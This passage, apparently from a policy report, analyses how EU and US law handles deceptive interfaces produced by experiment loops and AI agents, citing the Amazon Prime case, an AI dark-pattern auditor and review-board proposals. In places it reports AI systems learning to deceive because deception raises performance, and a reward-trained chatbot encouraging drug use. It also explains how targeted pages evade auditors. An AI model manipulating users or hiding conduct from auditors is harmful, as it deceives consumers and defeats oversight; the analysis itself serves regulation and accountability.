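| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | The usual yardstick is the average consumer |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The wording does not require it | Covers only online platforms, and leaves out practices under consumer or data-protection law |
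| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | The wording does not require it | Still a proposal |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Civil penalties usually depend on what the company knew |
| California privacy law | No, but intent is a factor | Covers privacy choices, not purchases |

### Significant harm under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

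The words "or the effect" matter most for experiment loops. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added those that merely have that effect. "Purposefully" still seems to require a purpose, but the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the word loosely. They include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because the system learned from data full of manipulation. They also mention systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance, which describes instrumental manipulation well. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts.

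The law makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the supplier took suitable precautions. A loop that shows a false countdown once by accident might qualify, but one that keeps the countdown because sales rose seems unlikely to.

The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts among the factors to weigh, but adds that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. If a false countdown led a million shoppers to spend €20 each on things they would not otherwise have bought, they could lose up to €20 million in total, with no one losing more than €20. A regulator could point to the scale, but the Commission also says the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or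 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban is therefore a poor fit for online shops, whose conversion experiments tend to do a small amount of harm to each of many people.

The ban fits chatbots better. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes some users into extreme exercise without rest or water. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend the harm, as long as it was foreseeable and the provider didn't take adequate precautions. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged drug use among the few users who rewarded it, would probably be a similar case if a company released it. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but for highly personalised manipulation they may consider specific individuals instead.

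The Act also applies only to AI systems. The term clearly covers an agent built on a language model, but probably not an ordinary A/B test whose result a manager reads in a spreadsheet, even if the test selects the same page.

### Consumer law and platform law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with the false countdown much more easily, because its blacklist includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to rush the buyer. Authorities don't have to prove intention, negligence or loss, and a practice only has to be capable of changing an average consumer's decision. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly, so a true "only three left" notice could break the law if the shop expects two hundred more tomorrow. The directive also treats disproportionate barriers to ending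 a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice, which could help authorities challenge the six-step cancellation page.

The average consumer in this law is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A renewal page that confuses 2% of customers might not mislead such a person. The directive has a separate test for groups that are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, but it applies only if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them. A company whose agent found the page by trial and error would argue that it could not have foreseen this effect.

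Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. The word "operating" matters because a company still operates its interface when an AI agent chooses the pages. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because the site sold blue check marks that users could mistake for proof of identity.

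However, the article covers platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, but not shops that sell their own goods. It also excludes anything the 2005 directive or EU data-protection law already covers, which includes most manipulation aimed at sales.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would close much of this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the law would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit traders from running their online interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". As under the directive, a breach would depend on the likely effect, regardless of the designer's state of mind. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

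The proposal also lists designs that would always be illegal. The law would ban false claims that a product has almost sold out, for example, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could extend the list without new legislation, which should help if agents find tricks that nobody has named yet.

If the law bans one wording, an agent running experiments could find the closest wording that is still legal. Article 29 addresses this by prohibiting any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for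 saying goodbye could therefore fall under consumer law even if it sells them nothing at that moment.

The rules on personalisation are weaker. The proposal would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not have to collect more data to find out. A rule that depends on the trader's knowledge is poorly suited to software that can exploit a weakness without identifying it. For example, a contextual bandit may learn that people who visit at three in the morning on an old phone accept worse prices, without anyone at the company knowing that many of them are in debt. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also points out that the proposal leaves out a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, although the Commission's own impact assessment had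 favoured one.

Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so companies are unlikely to have to comply before 2028.

### The Amazon Prime case

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires intent, and the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so on this point American law suits experiment loops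 better than the AI Act does.

The FTC can generally seek civil penalties from a first offender only if the company broke a specific rule or statute and knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that its conduct was illegal. One such statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers subscriptions that renew automatically. Sellers must disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent, and offer a simple way to cancel.

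The FTC sued Amazon under ROSCA, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription service without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. Five days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing all the terms, according to the settlement order reproduced in *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, in September 2025. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

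Amazon's internal documents were central to the case. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes a draft memo from late 2020 in which Amazon's designers and researchers described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Some employees pressed executives for changes. According to Mondaq's *FTC Names Senior Executives in Suit Against Amazon*, a clearer enrolment process was rejected in another draft memo because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. The FTC also cites a comment that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

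After Amazon made Prime's enrolment process clearer, sign-ups dropped and Amazon quickly reversed the changes, according to a lawyer on the FTC's trial team in *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025). This is the most relevant evidence for experiment loops, because people chose the design by its conversion rate, and a loop told to raise sign-ups would have made the same choice.

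But a loop might have left no memo admitting to tricks and no request from an employee for a change, because no employee had looked. The agent's own reasoning might not help either, since the models in MemeEconomy mentioned harm less often when under pressure. The FTC could still show that the design misled people, but might find it harder to show that the company knew, and so might recover refunds without a large penalty. The managers who control the system would find it harder to avoid liability. In the Amazon case, the judge found that two executives had the authority to control how people joined and left Prime, and handing the design to an agent does not remove that authority.

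The settlement requires Amazon to replace the button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon must also let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or long delay.

### Click to cancel and California's definition

The FTC had tried to impose a similar duty on every seller. Its "click-to-cancel" rule, adopted in October 2024, would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for costly rules. The court did not reject the idea itself. In December 2025 the FTC asked for comments on a petition to start again, but the first attempt had taken five years. ROSCA's duty to offer a "simple" way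 to cancel remains in force, though companies can dispute what counts as simple.

California's definition suits instrumental manipulation better than any of these. Under the state's privacy regulations, an interface is a dark pattern if it substantially subverts or impairs people's autonomy or choice, and the company's intent is only one factor. If a company creates such an interface unintentionally but learns of its effect and leaves it in place, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance also counts against the company, so a manager could not easily defend a page that won an experiment by saying she had avoided looking at it.

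California's definition of a dark pattern applies mainly to choices about personal data. Consent obtained through a dark pattern is not valid. The definition does not cover a false countdown on a pair of shoes, so the state relies on its general consumer law for that.

### Experiment logs as evidence

The log of an experiment loop could be better evidence than the Amazon memos. It records what each version looked like, who saw it, which version won and by how much. Because the software assigned visitors at random, the log also separates the effect of the design from that of the season or an advertising campaign, which a before-and-after comparison like the one at Amazon cannot do.

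Suppose a log shows that 4% of visitors joined a service through a clear page and 5% through a misleading one. If 20 million people then saw the misleading page, about a million joined, about 200,000 of them because of the design. A court could use that figure to set a penalty or the total for refunds, though nobody could identify those 200,000 among the million subscribers. The log would also show that the company had an honest alternative and knew how many sign-ups it would lose by using it.

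A helpful page can also raise the conversion rate, so investigators would still need to examine the designs and the refunds or complaints that followed.

Outsiders rarely see the results of a company's experiments. Companies treat them as trade secrets, and a private plaintiff usually has to file a lawsuit before she can demand them. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents during an investigation, but it needs some reason to start one. In the EU, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain how they test their algorithms. Approved researchers can also request these platforms' data to study risks to society, and the European Commission's 2025 rules mention A/B test results as an example of what they can request. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets. Both provisions apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which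 excludes most shops.

When logs can be used as evidence, a company that measures customer regret and keeps careful records creates proof against itself, while one that records only sales can claim ignorance. Rules like California's reduce the second company's advantage, as would requiring companies to keep logs for a minimum period.

### An AI auditor on 456 websites

Without the logs, outsiders can examine only what a site shows them, but software can do this well at scale. For example, Sun and colleagues built an agent to click through data requests and sent it to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. They wanted to find out how hard it was for people to use their right under California law to see their own data.

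On the 100 sites with human labels, the agent was right in 86.7% of its judgements about eight kinds of dark pattern. Always answering "absent" would already have been right about 68% of the time, because each pattern was absent from about that share of the sites on average. The agent was most accurate on needless additional steps (96.6%) and least accurate on hidden information (69.9%). When it identified a pattern correctly, it nearly always pointed to the right evidence, which would save a human investigator a good deal of work.

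On the other 356 sites, the agent found unreasonable barriers, such as demands for a government ID, in 48.6% of the processes it completed, but nobody checked these findings by hand.

The agent reported finishing 89% of the processes on these sites, but the researchers' stricter check put the figure at 79%. Across the whole study, forms that the agent could not fully open were the main cause of failure (24.4%), apart from unstable software and security barriers. If the unfinished sites had as many dark patterns as the others, the agent would have found about 59% of all the patterns on the 356 sites (0.79 × 0.744). The true share could be lower, because the researchers counted it as an audit failure when the agent could not find the request form, although a form that nobody can find may be the most effective dark pattern.

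The audit cost about $0.52 per site, or less than $240 for all 456. At that price, a regulator could check thousands of companies every month. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to select cases for human reviewers, which seems right given the error rates. They chose not to disguise the agent to get past security barriers. A regulator with legal powers could instead require companies to let its auditor in.

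### Why personalised pages escape an audit

Data brokers' request forms are fairly easy to audit because most visitors probably see the same form. Sun and colleagues based their human labels on one person in California going through the request processes, and they acknowledge that this may have missed variations.

A deceptive page is harder for auditors to find when it is part of an experiment. If a shop shows a false countdown to a random 10% of visitors, an auditor who makes ten fresh visits still has a 35% chance of never seeing it. More visits solve this problem, but they don't help if the shop uses a contextual bandit that shows the countdown only to people who have bought late at night on a phone. An auditor with a new browser and no purchases will never see it. Even an auditor who does see the countdown cannot tell whether others see it or why it was shown to her.

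Auditors can create test accounts with invented histories, but they have to guess which characteristics the system responds to, and the company may detect and block the accounts. They can also recruit real users to install a browser extension, as Farronato and colleagues did to study cookie banners. The extension shows what real people see, but it also collects sensitive data about them, and the volunteers may differ from the customers whom a system exploits.

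A site may show auditors something different from what its users see. Software that blocks bots may send an automated auditor to a simpler page without anyone planning it, and a company that sees a regulator's IP address in its logs can switch off a test. The company's records are the only reliable way to find out what each group of users saw.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Proposals to open up those records, or to have outsiders approve experiments in advance, largely go back to a dispute over a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand.

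When Facebook's Adam Kramer and two academic colleagues published the results in 2014, many people were outraged that the company had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. US rules on human-subjects research require informed consent and approval by an ethics board, but they mainly cover government-funded research and research that institutions have agreed to place under them. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided its board did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent.

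Defenders replied that Facebook changed its feed all the time and that the experiment's effect was tiny. They had a point, since a company that made the same change for every user without measuring anything would have caused no scandal. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to see an experiment as riskier than imposing one of its versions on everyone untested.

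Facebook set up an internal review process for research later that year. But companies also learned from the dispute that publishing an experiment could be more dangerous than running one.

### Review boards and registers

In 2013, a year before the dispute, the legal scholar Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", modelled on the ethics boards at universities. Two US senators, Mark Warner and Deb Fischer, put a version of this idea into the DETOUR Act, a 2019 bill that Congress has not passed. It would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get informed consent for behavioural experiments and have an independent board review them. The services would also have had to tell users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or conversion.

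The obvious objection to board review is the cost of staff. If five board members each spent 15 minutes on every one of Microsoft's 100,000 annual tests, the work would take about 70 full-time staff, even before agents add more tests. Asking users to consent to each test wouldn't work, because most would dismiss the request, and those who agreed might not be typical.

A narrower duty would be more practical. The board could review only tests that change how a company discloses prices, obtains consent, or handles refusals and cancellations, along with tests aimed at vulnerable people. If one test in fifty met this description, there would be 2,000 to review, and having five members spend an hour each on every test would take the equivalent of about six full-time staff. It would be hard to decide which tests qualify, because an agent that rewrites whole pages may change how clearly a fee appears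 without recording it as a change to the fee.

Companies could record each experiment in a public register before it begins, listing its target metric, guardrails and planned length, and add the result afterwards. Medical researchers already register clinical trials in advance to make bad results harder to hide. Registration would not require approval, so it would cause little delay. The register would also show when a company had tested a clearer page and dropped it.

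Companies reasonably object that a public register would reveal their plans to competitors. People and agents could also use a searchable list of which designs raised sales, and by how much, as a manual for manipulation. A confidential register, open to regulators and approved researchers, would avoid most of these problems. Another option is to publish entries after a year or two, when they have lost much of their commercial value.

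Meyer's argument applies to both proposals. If companies have to report experiments but not ordinary changes, some will stop testing and ship what they expect to sell. Users would then face the same designs, with less evidence about their effects. A fairer rule would cover any change to prices, consent or cancellation that reaches many people, whether or not the company tested it first.

A register's usefulness also depends on what companies put in it. An entry that reads "new checkout layout, conversion up 6%" could describe a clearer form or a fake countdown timer, so each entry would need screenshots of every version, or the exact instructions and sample conversations if the product is a chatbot. Regulators could then search the entries with software like the data-broker auditor, without getting past a CAPTCHA or guessing who sees which page.
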